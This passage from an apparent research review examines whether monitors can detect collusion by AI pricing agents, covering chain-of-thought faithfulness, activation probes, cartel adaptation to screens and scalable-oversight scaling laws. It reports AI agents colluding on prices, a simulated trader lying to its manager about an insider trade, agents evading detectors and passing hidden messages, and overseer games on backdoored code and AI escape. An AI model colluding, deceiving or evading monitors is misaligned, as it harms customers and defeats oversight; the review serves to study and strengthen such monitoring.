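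Where a market cannot be copied, Tran and Yu suggest comparing the effects of price cuts across similar markets. Sellers sometimes cut prices for their own reasons, and an authority can observe how their rivals react. German petrol stations, for instance, became quicker to match a rival's cut after all the stations in a market adopted pricing software. To tell whether such a reaction is punishment, the authority would need to know how far a station would have followed the cut if it cared only about that day's profit. That depends on costs and demand, on which the stations themselves have the best data.

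## Do an agent's reasoning and internal states show it?

Investigators could avoid copying a market and forcing a price cut if an agent's own text or internal states reliably showed whether it was colluding. Two studies from late 2026 cast doubt on whether they do. Lee and Park examined the reasoning of pricing agents, while Mohsin and Rahman examined activation probes on committee decisions and code review rather than on markets.

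### What pricing agents wrote and how they priced

Reasoning is faithful if it reflects what drives a model's behaviour. To measure faithfulness, Lee and Park had nine language models play the standard pricing game for 300 rounds per run. Each run had two or three sellers, all using the same model. In each round, an agent saw the previous prices and its total profit so far, reasoned step by step and set a price. One instruction stressed long-run profit, and another added that a lower price may increase sales.

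A separate language model then listed the causal claims in the two-seller agents' reasoning, such as the claim that a rival's price affects the agent's own sales. The researchers kept every claim that appeared in at least five rounds of a run. They compared these claims with links they found in the data, mainly with a Granger test, which checks whether past values of one series help to predict another. If a rival's recent prices improve a forecast based on the agent's own past prices, the test records a link from the rival's price to the agent's.

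Both lists covered the same four variables: the agent's price, its rival's price, and the agent's sales and profit. The faithfulness score is

$$C=\frac{3J+2\phi+1}{6}$$

where $J$ is the number of links on both lists divided by the number on either, and $\phi$ is the share of the common links that point in the same direction. Suppose that the reasoning contains three links, the data contain three, and two of them match. There are four different links in all, so $J$ is 0.5. If one of the two matching links points the same way on both lists, $\phi$ is also 0.5 and the score is 0.58. A perfect match scores 1.

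Lee and Park also measured an intent gap. They used a word list to classify each round's reasoning as competitive, cooperative or neutral. They counted a price as competitive if it was clearly below the rival's previous price, cooperative if it was clearly above, and neutral otherwise. The gap is 0 if each category is as common in the reasoning as in the prices, and 1 if the reasoning and the prices have no category in common.

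| Model (two sellers) | Collusion index | Faithfulness | Intent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | −0.30 | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | −0.82 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 9B | −0.89 | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | −1.13 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.20 | 0.67 | 0.35 |

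Low faithfulness was not a sign of collusion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest collusion index and one of the lowest faithfulness scores, but GPT-5 had the second-highest index and the highest faithfulness score. Lee and Park report a rank correlation of −0.30 between the two measures, but their published averages give +0.50. With only nine models, neither correlation is reliably different from zero.

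The positive indices in the table are too high. For two sellers, the study used profit benchmarks of 0.183 and 0.316 instead of the standard game's 0.223 and 0.337. As a result, its index reaches 1.16 in some rounds, although two sellers cannot jointly earn more than a monopoly. With the standard benchmarks, the index would be about 0.79 for Sonnet 4.5, 0.30 for GPT-5 and 0.08 for Haiku 4.5. The order of the models would stay the same.

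### Faithfulness is not the same as detection

Lee and Park conclude that chain-of-thought monitoring is not a sufficient safeguard by itself against collusion by pricing agents. Their paper's title makes a stronger claim, that such monitoring "cannot detect collusion", which their experiments do not show. They never had a monitor read the reasoning and decide which runs were collusive, so the study has no recall or false-alarm rate.

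Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, explain why the difference matters. Monitorability is whether a given monitor can detect the conduct better than a simple baseline. A monitor can fail even when it has all the evidence it needs. In one of their tests, three language models graded analyses of software vulnerabilities after seeing the code, the reasoning, the answer and the correct answer. For the main model tested, they gave the right grade only 42% of the time, while grading every analysis "correct" would have scored 53%. By 2025, researchers had begun to shift from faithfulness to monitorability, as *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes.

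Some of Lee and Park's results are encouraging for monitors. They write that a regulator could identify coordination in the Claude models from the reasoning alone. The six open models, most of which earned less than competitive profits, used no cooperative language, so a monitor that searched for such language would have raised no false alarms about them. Across the nine models, those with a higher collusion index tended to have a smaller intent gap (a rank correlation of −0.80, calculated from the table). However, the three models with the highest indices were also the most capable, so capability might explain both the higher indices and the smaller gaps.

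The measures have weaknesses. Two sellers that hold the monopoly price for 300 rounds count as neutral, because neither prices above the other. An agent could therefore have a small intent gap without ever mentioning cooperation. The gap also compares totals for a whole run, so an agent that wrote about cooperation in one half and raised its price in the other could still score zero. Lee and Park had people check the causal claims in 40 pieces of reasoning, none from a Claude model, but report no such check of the word list.

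Faithfulness scores may also be unfairly low for a stable cartel, because a Granger test can find a link only if prices move. In the three-seller game, the researchers counted how often agents mentioned each rival's price. The Sonnet agents in one run referred to every rival, but the test found only one of the six possible links. In a typical run, Sonnet's prices settled near the monopoly level within 20 rounds, leaving little movement for the test to detect. Some links in the two-seller score, such as the one from price to sales, depend on the simulated customers, so an agent can raise its score by describing demand correctly, whatever its reasons for choosing a price.

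The samples were small too. Each model had six to ten runs with two sellers, split between the two instructions, and at most six with three sellers. None of the models is newer than 2025.

### Letting a monitor read the reasoning

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* contains the direct test that Lee and Park's study lacks. The researchers used a small, 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They replayed ten pricing games from every period to find the 50 moments that most increased future profits and the 50 that most reduced them. They used the model's internal states at those moments to calculate a direction that separates collusive from competitive behaviour, then shifted its internal states along this direction while it wrote its reasoning.

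A strong push towards competition gave an average price of 1.49 and a collusion index of 0.01. An equally strong push towards collusion gave 1.77 and 0.78. When a language model read the reasoning and estimated the chance that the agent was colluding, its answer stayed between 32% and 34% throughout. Seven judge models, most of them larger than the agent, also failed to track the change.

This is the best evidence for the claim in Lee and Park's title, but it has limits. The researchers artificially altered the agent's internal states, which may have made its text match its actions less closely than it would in ordinary reasoning. The judges may also have been right not to call the high prices collusion, since some agents keep prices high without any threat to punish a rival. The wording of the question also mattered. When the judge estimated whether the reasoning pointed to a price increase,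 its answer rose with the push towards collusion, though only from 49.5% to 54.4%.

Other evidence shows that an agent's text can influence its prices. When Fish and colleagues replaced their GPT-4 agents' plans with sentences about undercutting the competitor, the next price fell by 0.038 on average. It rose by about the same amount when they inserted sentences about avoiding price wars. But only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' own plans mentioned a price war, so a monitor searching for that phrase would have found it in about one sentence in 370.

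Pricing may also be too easy a task for a model to write out much of its reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* cites research showing that a model must write out its reasoning when a problem is hard enough, but copying a rival's last price is not hard. Keppo and colleagues therefore argue that outcomes are the only feasible evidence for now, and compare this with cartel enforcement against people, which targets conduct rather than thoughts. Lee and Park also want audits of outcomes to remain the main basis for oversight. However, outcomes alone may not show what an agent was trying to do.

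### What collusion probes respond to

Activation probes may help detect collusion when an agent's text is unhelpful. The NARCBench probe and the AcMAS detector both did well in their original tests, but in those tests every colluder had been told to collude and no honest agent had. A probe could therefore score well by detecting the instruction, whether or not the agent acted on it. Rose and colleagues, who built NARCBench, acknowledge that their probes might respond to features of the prompt.

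Mohsin and Rahman designed a set of tests to separate receiving the instruction from deciding to follow it. In the main test, three to eight agents discussed a case in public for four rounds and then voted between a fair option and a worse one. Some agents were privately instructed to steer the group towards the worse option without being noticed. In other runs, agents received the same instruction with a note saying that they had decided not to follow it. Other groups coordinated honestly in private or openly stated a preference. The researchers ran 2,500 of these discussions, almost all with Qwen3-14B, an openly available model, and another 1,476 in which the agents reviewed changes to software.

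The tests revealed three flaws in the usual way of evaluating monitors. One is scoring a discussion after the vote, when the result is known. A simple rule that flagged any vote for the worse option then had an AUROC of 0.990, but it could detect nothing before the vote. Language models that read the public discussion had an AUROC of 0.97 after the vote and 0.67 before it. Li and colleagues had a similar problem. Their monitor correctly classified all 22 cases in which misleading advice might have changed a model's answer, but a rule that used only the final answer would have done just as well.

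The most damaging flaw is the failure to test detectors on agents that refuse to collude. The published NARCBench method had an AUROC of 0.46 at distinguishing colluders from agents that had refused the same instruction, no better than guessing. A reconstruction of AcMAS flagged 88% of colluders, but also 85% of refusers and 76% of honest coordinators. Even a classifier given only the length and number of an agent's messages, its place in the speaking order and the group's size separated colluders from ordinary honest agents with an AUROC of 0.88.

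Mohsin and Rahman then trained a stronger probe with refusers among the innocent examples. Before the vote, it caught 86% of collusion attempts with a 1% false-alarm rate, and its AUROC between colluders and refusers was 1.00. But the AUROC fell to 0.61 when the researchers removed the instruction and the private messages from the text the model processed. The probe had relied mostly on the instruction and the note of refusal. It also flagged 59% of the runs in which colluders had received the instruction but neither made a private deal nor voted as told.

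Repeating the removal test gave somewhat better scores of 0.75 on code review, 0.77 with a larger Qwen model and 0.80 with a Mistral model. Removing the instruction still lowered the score sharply in every case, though the test may exaggerate the problem because the probe had never been given text with the instruction cut out.

The remaining flaw is in the comparison with monitors that read text. In 57% of the collusion attempts, no colluder argued for the worse option in public before the vote. To see how much any reader could have found, the researchers labelled which option each public message supported and trained a classifier on these labels. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the classifier caught only 5% of attempts, and none of those in which the colluders had not publicly argued for the worse option. The probe's advantage therefore came largely from its access to the private instruction,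 which was not in the public record.

The probe can still be useful. An outsider might hide an instruction in the data that a trading agent reads, and a bank could want an alarm even if the agent ignored the instruction. But such an alarm is evidence about what the agent received, so it would be unfair to treat it as proof that the agent acted on it.

### Detecting the decision

Mohsin and Rahman looked for the decision itself by instructing agents to collude but telling them that the choice was theirs. Of these agents, 1,802 colluded and 560 refused. All had the same prompt, so a probe trained to tell the two groups apart could not rely on the instruction. The probe achieved an AUROC of 0.93 in the main test, and still reached 0.73 after the researchers removed the instruction. The activations therefore contain some information about the decision.

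However, this probe is a weak monitor. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best version caught 45% of attempts, and more training examples did not help. In the earlier example, where 20 of 1,000 markets are collusive, it would flag nine of the collusive markets and about ten of the 980 others. Its worst false alarms were about agents that coordinated honestly in private.

The researchers also removed the instruction and trained the goal into the model instead. They used replies from agents that had colluded to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. In a pilot, agents with the altered weights voted for the worse option 96% of the time, even though no prompt mentioned collusion. The stronger probe separated them from similarly trained honest agents with an AUROC of 0.995, and it worked almost as well on messages written before any colluder had publicly argued for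 the worse option.

The result shows that probes can respond to more than an instruction, but it covers only ten scenarios, and the training may have left some trace in the model other than a goal. The alarm threshold also did not carry over. The probe flagged every guilty run, but it also flagged 21% of runs with the honestly trained agents and 28% of runs with the original model.

Pricing agents that drift towards high prices have not been told or trained to collude. The closest test to this case used published conversations in which agents had begun to collude on their own. The stronger probe did no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.50, while a simple word-count classifier reached 0.89 because the agents discussed their plans openly. A text monitor may therefore be the better tool when pricing agents write their plans down. Neither method has been shown to work when they don't.

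Probes for lying have done better. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on about 163,000 conversations to detect statements that a model has reason to believe are false. On agents given a secret task, their best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, slightly above the 0.977 of the best text monitor that saw only the agents' actions. The innocent examples included steps these agents took before starting the secret task, so recognising the instruction was not enough to tell guilty steps from innocent ones. In another test, two models gave the same denial that they had a hidden goal. The probe flagged 94% of the denials that were lies and 3% of the honest ones.

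A probe of this kind would suit the simulated trader that bought shares on an inside tip and then gave its manager a false reason for the trade. It is less likely to catch a pricing agent that keeps its price high and says nothing false about it.

High AUROCs can also hide poor results at a strict threshold. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a probe for falsified statements with an AUROC of 0.979. The probe caught 57% of the runs that contained such statements at a 2% false-alarm rate on ordinary turns, but only 19% at a 1% rate.

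### Controls for a market monitor

A credible test of a market monitor needs versions of these controls. Pricing agents are harder to test because they usually see past prices before setting the next one, so a probe could merely learn to recognise a history of high prices. The table adapts the controls to the pricing game.

| Control | Shortcut it rules out | How to apply it to pricing agents |
|---|---|---|
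| Score before the outcome | Reading the result | Score the agent before it announces its price |
| Same history, different goal | Recognising high past prices | Give two agents identical histories, but tell one to ignore future profits |
| Agents that refuse | Recognising a collusive message | Send the same proposal to agents that accept it and agents that reject it |
| Collusion without instructions | Recognising an order to collude | Include agents that learned to punish price cuts while pursuing profit |
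| A trivial rival | Using message length or the latest price | Check whether a rule with only those facts does as well |
| A limit for text monitors | Mistaking better access for better detection | Count how many cartels leave any sign in the text |
| New conditions | Fitting the threshold to one test | Change the product, currency and wording, then measure false alarms again |

The researcher also needs a way to label agents as guilty without relying on high prices alone. One way is to force a price cut and check whether the agent punishes it. Tran and Yu's audits already provide suitable pairs, such as the two small models that charged the same price although only one punished cuts. If a monitor could pick out the punishing model from its reasoning or activations, it would have found evidence of the threat itself and not only of the high price.

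Such a test needs many innocent runs. If a monitor raises no false alarms in $n$ independent innocent runs, the 95% upper limit on its false-alarm rate is roughly $3/n$. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 innocent runs without a false alarm, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. The 300 rounds within one run don't count as independent runs, because each round depends on the ones before. Computing power should not be a serious obstacle, at least with small open models. Mohsin and Rahman's entire project took about 606 hours of processing time on two ordinary graphics cards.

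## Do monitors still work when agents adapt to them?

Few of the cartels and agents in these studies knew which test they would face. A cartel or agent that knows the test can change its conduct to pass it. Economists have studied this problem in human cartels for decades, and their starting point is that passing a test can cost a cartel money. If a monitor flags high prices, for example, the cartel has to charge less, which benefits customers even if the monitor never catches anyone.

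*The Deterrent Effect of Antitrust Enforcement* reports some evidence of deterrence in the bread industry, where markups fell when enforcement increased and firms faced a credible threat of large damages. In the paper's theoretical model, a cartel that fears detection charges a price between the competitive price and the price it would choose without enforcement. Harrington (2005), in *Optimal Cartel Pricing in the Presence of an Antitrust Authority*, likewise finds that a cartel's long-run price falls as the chance of detection rises.

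### How cartels price when somebody is watching

*Cartel pricing dynamics in the presence of an antitrust authority* (Harrington, 2004) assumes that sharp price changes make customers suspicious, so a new cartel in its model raises its price in small steps. In one simulated market, a cartel of two firms took more than 30 periods to raise its price from 33 to 45. A cartel of four firms started from a lower price and had more to gain from each increase, so it took more risk and went from 20 to 37 in 13 periods.

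In Harrington and Chen (2005), *Cartel Pricing Dynamics with Cost Variability and Endogenous Buyer Detection*, buyers become suspicious when a price change looks unlikely given recent ones. The cartel at first raises its price with little regard to costs. Later it passes on changes in cost, but less fully and more slowly than competing firms would. This caution makes its prices unusually steady, which is another sign of collusion.

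Watching for price changes can also help a cartel. Suppose both sellers in the standard pricing game charge the monopoly price. One could gain about 0.07 by undercutting the other for one period, but it would then lose about 0.11 in a one-period price war. If it values the next period half as much as the present one, the loss counts as only about 0.06, so it cheats. If a monitor flags sharp price drops, and a price war therefore brings a 10% chance of a fine of 0.40, the expected loss from the war rises to 0.15. That counts as about 0.08 today, so cheating no longer pays and the cartel becomes stable.

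Harrington shows that antitrust penalties can therefore allow a cartel to charge more in the long run than it could without them. The result is clearest when steady prices never arouse suspicion. *Competition Policy and Cartel Size* (Bos and Harrington, 2014) describes how enforcement can also raise cartel prices by enlarging the smallest stable cartels.

### Tests that a cartel cannot turn to its advantage

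In *Screening Adaptive Cartels*, Ortner, Chassang and colleagues (2022) looked for tests that don't help firms collude. They begin with an extreme case in which firms are too impatient to collude, and competition drives the winning bid down to cost. An authority then announces that it will penalise every firm in the market if the winning bid ever changes sharply. The firms can now all bid the maximum and threaten to return to competitive bidding if anyone undercuts. That return would make the winning bid fall sharply, so every firm would be penalised, including the one that undercut. A large enough penalty therefore deters firms from competing.

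Their solution is what they call a safe test, which competing firms pass almost surely whatever their market is like. A firm competes, in their sense, if each of its bids is the most profitable one for that auction, given how its rivals bid. If the authority examines $M$ auctions, a safe test satisfies

$$\Pr(\text{a competing firm fails})\le G(M),\qquad G(M)\to 0\ \text{ as } M \text{ grows}$$

for every combination of costs and information that the authority considers possible. The firm must also pass when its rivals are colluding, and this is why a safe test does not help cartels. A member that wants to leave can simply start to compete, and the others cannot make it fail. They therefore cannot use the authority's penalty to keep it in line.

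In the online appendix to *Screening Adaptive Cartels* (2025), a later version of the paper, Ortner, Chassang and Kawai express this as a lower bound on the firm's profits. Rivals can use the test to reduce those profits by at most the penalty multiplied by the small chance of a false alarm. This loss can shrink towards zero as the records grow, so the test makes no new cartel possible and hardly affects firms that compete.

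Several familiar screens do not meet this standard. A screen that flags a whole tender may implicate an honest firm that bid against a cartel. Ortner and colleagues suggest replacing such screens with similar tests applied to each firm separately. The missing-bids test already meets the standard, and a regret audit rests on a similar idea.

Firms that understand a safe test will almost always pass it, even those that still collude. An authority can therefore learn little about whether the test works by counting alarms, and has to look at prices instead.

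### How much a safe test costs a cartel

Ortner and colleagues prove with an example that a safe test can break up a cartel without raising an alarm. Two firms bid repeatedly for contracts, and the buyer cancels an auction if only one firm bids. Without a test, the cartel's best plan is for both firms to bid the reserve price every time, so that the winner is chosen at random.

The test flags a firm that ties or narrowly loses too often. Suppose preparing a bid costs 2% of the reserve price. A firm that is competing bids only if its margin would at least cover that cost, so it would give up 0.1% of the reserve price to improve its chance of winning by more than five percentage points. It should therefore tie or lose by less than 0.1% in no more than about 5% of auctions.

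To pass the monitor's test, the cartel has to leave gaps between its bids, which means the winner must sometimes bid below the reserve price. This makes the cartel less profitable, so its members have less to lose by cheating. They have to lower the price further to reduce the temptation to cheat, which cuts profits again. For firms that were only just patient enough to collude, this repeats until collusion is no longer worthwhile.

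But the effect may be very small. With bidding costs of 2%, the paper's formulas imply that even the best version of this test lowers the cartel's average price by no more than 0.25% of the reserve price. Collusion breaks down only if firms value the next auction's profit between 0.51020 and 0.51023 times as much as the current one's. More patient firms would accept the slightly lower price and keep colluding.

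### What real cartels did

Ortner and colleagues suspect that some Japanese firms had adapted to screens for suspiciously similar bids. In about 400 auctions in Tsuchiura between 2007 and 2009, few winning bids were close to the reserve price, and unusually few bids won or lost by a narrow margin. Both patterns would help a cartel avoid such screens, but the second would make it fail the missing-bids test.

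The paper calls this evidence suggestive. It does not compare bids from before and after an authority adopted a screen, and it mentions that a mediator who coordinates a cartel's bids could also produce the same gap.

*A Field Experiment on Antitrust Compliance* (Kawai and Nakabayashi, 2024) provides better evidence. It tested more than 4,000 Japanese construction firms for signs of collusion in auctions where the bid with the highest ratio of quality to price wins. When two competing firms nearly tie on this score, the winner should not systematically have the lower price. A cartel may produce this pattern because an agreed winner with low quality has to bid low, while its better-rated partners bid much higher and narrowly lose.

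Kawai and Nakabayashi selected the 240 firms with the clearest signs of collusion. In February 2019 they wrote to 107 of them, explaining the test and showing each firm its own results. Among recipients that had failed this test, narrow losers had bid 2.0% more than winners before the letters and bid 0.3% more afterwards. Among firms that received no letter, the gap fell only from 1.9% to 1.4%. Chance alone would produce a difference this large between the two groups about 5% of the time. Results from a second version of the test, which compares firms with nearly equal prices, also changed in the expected direction, but not significantly.

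Prices did not fall. Winning bids stayed at about 95% of the reserve price, but more of the losing bids were now above it and so could not win. Kawai and Nakabayashi conclude that the firms continued to collude and concealed the evidence. Bidding above the reserve price is much like not bidding, which is a well-known sign of bid rigging. The experiment is strong evidence that firms adapt, but because the letters came from researchers and threatened no penalty, it is weak evidence about whether a screen backed by fines would deter collusion.

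A cartel may also pass a test because it is well organised. *Swimming in Dark Water* (Imhof, Madies and Huber, 2026) studies the written agreement of the Ticino road-building cartel. Members gave contracts mainly to the firms likely to have the lowest costs. The agreement required members to support cover bids with a cost calculation for every item and to avoid identical amounts.

Imhof and colleagues then applied two standard tests of whether bids relate to costs as they would under competition. Of 103 pairs of firms, 42% passed both tests and only 4% failed both, although the cartel had raised prices by at least 45%. After the cartel collapsed, half of the 26 pairs that the researchers could fully test passed both, so the tests barely distinguished collusion from competition, though this second sample is small. The researchers infer that the cartel deliberately imitated competition, but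 assigning work to the firm with the lowest costs also maximises a cartel's profit, so some of the resemblance may be a by-product. They expect that simple screens of the distribution of bids would have detected the cartel.

### Three ways in which AI agents change

The economic models describe firms that understand the test, foresee the penalty and choose their conduct on purpose. AI agents may do none of these things. It therefore helps to distinguish between a firm that deliberately alters its agent, an agent that learns from penalties, and one that changes for unrelated reasons.

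A firm that rewrites its agent's instructions to pass a known screen resembles the cartels in the models. People decide to rewrite the instructions, so the threat of a fine can influence that decision. The main difference is speed, because a firm can copy a new instruction to all its agents at once, while the Ticino cartel met weekly. Since agents are easy to replace, the authority has to keep its records by firm rather than by agent.

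An agent can learn from penalties without knowing anything about the monitor. If its reward falls whenever the monitor flags it, training favours whatever reduces the flags. This is useful when the penalty depends on the harm itself, as in Garra's pricing experiment, where agents could reduce the damages only by charging less.

The danger is greater when the penalty depends on a sign of misconduct, such as a phrase in the agent's reasoning, because the sign can disappear while the misconduct continues. Idowu and colleagues warn that agents may learn to evade a detector once they associate certain patterns with penalties. They also cite studies in which language-model agents exchanged hidden messages that an overseer could not detect. A trading agent penalised by a surveillance rule might similarly shift towards manipulation that the rule does not cover.

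A fine imposed long after an offence does little to teach an agent to avoid it. In the safe-test model, the authority acts once, after many auctions, and firms take this into account from the beginning. A program that updates its strategy after each period may never link the fine to prices it charged thousands of periods earlier. A language-model agent that has not been told about the authority has no particular reason to expect a fine. Deterrence then has to work through the people who deploy the agent. But an agent unaware of a screen has no reason to avoid it, and Ortner and colleagues note that screens may catch more cartels when firms do not adapt.

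Learning agents that are still experimenting could fail even a safe test without colluding, but they act quickly, which helps the authority collect data. Suppose that a competing firm narrowly loses at most 5% of auctions and the test allows 10%. The formula in Ortner and colleagues' proof then guarantees a false-alarm rate below 5% after about 2,400 auctions. The Tsuchiura sample has only a sixth as many, but an agent that bids once a second would reach 2,400 in 40 minutes.

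An agent's behavior can drift without anyone trying to evade a monitor, when a developer updates the model or a user edits the prompt. This drift can cause missed cases and false alarms. Changing one sentence stopped GPT-5.2 from punishing price cuts, and Mohsin and Rahman's probe raised far more false alarms under new conditions. If many firms use the same model, an update may also change all their prices on the same day, which could look like coordination.

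Records of model versions and prompts would help an investigator tell drift from evasion, as would profit data. In the Japanese experiment, the suspicious statistic improved while prices stayed the same, which an unrelated software update would seldom cause.

### Defences and the evidence for them

The evidence best supports using several different signals. The Japanese firms that adapted to one test began to show another sign of collusion, and Ticino's bids followed costs but probably still had a suspicious distribution. Ortner and colleagues prove that an authority can combine tests without losing safety. It can flag a firm that fails any one of several safe tests, or run a simple but unsafe screen first and act only if the firm also fails a safe test. Adding tests can increase false alarms, though. Five tests with a 1% false-alarm rate each could together flag up to 5% of competing firms.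 The signals also have to measure different things, because a cartel that spread its bids out would probably look less suspicious on two statistics that both measure how close bids are.

Another defence is to keep test dates secret. Suppose that a cartel earns an extra \$1 million a month and an authority checks one month a year. If the cartel knows which month, it can compete for that month and lose only \$1 million. If every month has a one-in-twelve chance of a check and the check always detects collusion, any fine above \$12 million makes collusion unprofitable all year. Ortner and colleagues state that their main results hold for a random test date, and Idowu and colleagues recommend random audits for the same reason. Neither group tested this on AI agents.

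Retraining a monitor on new cases can help it keep up. Retraining on local tenders worked well when researchers applied Swiss screens in Okinawa, but this tested transfer between countries, not whether the screens could catch a cartel trying to evade them. New training data may also contain undetected collusion. In Ticino, the lowest bids were close to or above the official engineers' cost estimates while the cartel was active, and about 30 percentage points below them after it collapsed. The engineers had probably based their estimates on earlier cartel prices. A monitor repeatedly retrained on data from the same market could also treat cartel prices as normal. Imhof and colleagues recommend independent cost estimates and comparisons with other regions.

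Developers can also keep a monitor's output out of an agent's training reward, so that training does not directly teach the agent to avoid the monitor. The monitor then no longer directly influences the agent's behavior. A firm could instead deduct a penalty for overcharging from the reward and use the monitors of text and internal states only to check the result. The case for this separation rests mostly on reasoning, since no experiment with market agents has tested it yet. The separation would also be incomplete if the firm kept discarding versions of the agent that the monitor flagged, because the remaining versions would be those that happened to pass.

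The most robust defence is a standard that colluding sellers can meet only by colluding less. A strict limit on regret is the closest example. If the auditor knew two colluding sellers' costs, the sellers could meet the limit only by lowering their prices, however well they understood the audit. Researchers could test this directly by training pricing agents under such a limit and measuring both how far their prices fall and how often they meet it.

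## Can an AI overseer be trusted to watch other AI systems?

No regulator has enough staff to run such tests by hand across a whole market. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms and markets, handles a billion rows of data a day, according to its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi (2026), in *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*. A person who checked one row a second for eight hours would get through 28,800, so checking a day's data would take almost 35,000 people. They would still be too slow to stop an order that an agent places and cancels within a second. Someone assigned to one firm would also miss a pattern spread across twenty firms.

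Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in *Agents of change* (2026) that keeping a human in the loop for every action an agent takes is "unlikely to be realistic". The Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were sufficient, and Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, described the speech as a potential change of approach. The problem is not yet acute in trading, where Breeden said firms still use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but she warned that this could change quickly.

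The FCA wants AI to do some of its supervision. In June 2026 its chief, Rathi, said it was exploring agents as a "first responder" in monitoring wholesale markets. *Threats to financial system 'on steroids' after AI boom, FCA chief warns* (Lyon, 2026) reports that in October he called the threats to market integrity "as serious as I have seen them". His draft speech, described in EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews*, suggested that agents could review cases, combine firms' returns with intelligence and point out gaps to staff. Human specialists would keep the difficult judgments, including those about manipulation by AI. The draft gave no timetable, but Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision* reports that the FCA intends to become an "agentic regulator" that automates more of its supervision.

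An AI overseer that screens cases for specialists has more influence than it seems to. The specialists can judge only the cases it passes on, using the details it includes. If it wrongly closes a case, no specialist will review that case.

### When the overseer is weaker than the agent

A regulator's AI may well be less capable than the agents it watches. Trading firms can afford the newest models, while a regulator may prefer an older one that it has tested thoroughly, or a cheap one that it can run on everything. Supervising a more capable system is the central problem of scalable oversight, which is research on how to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot check without help. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the aim as designing procedures that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one.

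*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an encouraging early result. People who could talk to an unreliable AI assistant while working on difficult tasks did substantially better than the assistant alone, and better than they had done without it. An assistant can therefore improve a person's judgment without being trustworthy by itself. But people took part in every task in that experiment, and a regulator with a billion rows of data a day cannot arrange that.

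Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured what happens when one AI has to supervise another. They had language models play four games, each with an overseer and an agent trying to defeat it, and gave every model a separate score for each role. The scores work like chess ratings. If the overseer's score is $G$ and the agent's is $H$, the overseer's chance of winning is

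$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{(H-G)/400}}$$

An overseer 400 points behind would win about 9% of the time. Engels and colleagues then compared these scores with each model's general ability, taken from a public chatbot ranking. The last column of the table gives their estimates for an agent 400 points above the overseer in general ability.

| Game | The overseer's task | Effect of greater general ability | Overseer's estimated success |
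|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the secret killer in a group discussion | Helps both, the overseer more | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Helps only the overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden malicious function in a program | Helps the agent far more | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a narrated scenario | Helps mainly the overseer | 9.4% |

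These are poor results for the overseer, even for Debate, where a judge who guessed would be right half the time. The estimate for code needs more caution than the others because the 10% comes from extending straight lines fitted to the actual games, in which even the strongest agents barely exceeded a 50% success rate against the weakest overseers. More capable agents wrote backdoors that worked more often, but their working backdoors were no more likely to fool the overseer than those of weaker agents.

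The estimates already account for a remedy called nested oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step. The next table applies the paper's formulas to an invented case in which the final agent is 500 points more capable than the first overseer, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role.

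| Overseer's success against an equally capable agent | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76% | 15% | 18% | 16% |
| 97% | 64% | 78% | 79% |

Intermediate overseers help considerably when the task strongly favours the overseer, but add little when the advantage is slight. Choosing the right task is therefore more useful than adding layers. Engels and colleagues likewise recommend forms of oversight that favour the overseer from the start and in which extra capability helps the overseer more than the agent.

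Some market tests don't require the overseer to be as capable as the system it watches. A regret audit uses the same arithmetic however clever the seller is, and the program that fined firms for dividing a market worked without a language model. Reading an agent's reasoning depends much more on the overseer's ability, because it has to understand what a stronger model meant. A more capable overseer may not solve that problem, since judge models, most of them larger than the pricing agent, failed to notice when researchers altered the agent's internal states.

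The games are limited evidence about markets because they used models from 2024 and early 2025, the researchers told the agents to deceive, and there was no trading. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes a procedure for supervising deployed agents, with formal guarantees. It draws on conformal methods, which use past cases to set a threshold that limits errors. Such guarantees generally require new cases to resemble past ones, and they may not if agents adapt to the monitor.

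### Shared blind spots

A capable overseer can still be a poor choice if it makes the same mistakes as the agent it monitors. Suppose a trading agent misreads a rule and concludes that a forbidden order is lawful. An overseer built on the same model might misread the rule in the same way and approve the order.

Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, so researchers have to separate this from a real similarity in their mistakes. One measure is

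$$k=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of cases in which both models are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share that chance would produce given their accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time would match in this way on 82% of cases. If they match on 91%, $k$ is 0.5.

Even a moderate $k$ can make a second test much less useful. In the earlier example of 1,000 markets, 57% of the alarms confirmed by a second, independent test were right. If $k$ were 0.5 for both guilty and innocent markets, both tests would flag about 14 guilty markets and 54 innocent ones, so only 21% of the confirmed alarms would be right.

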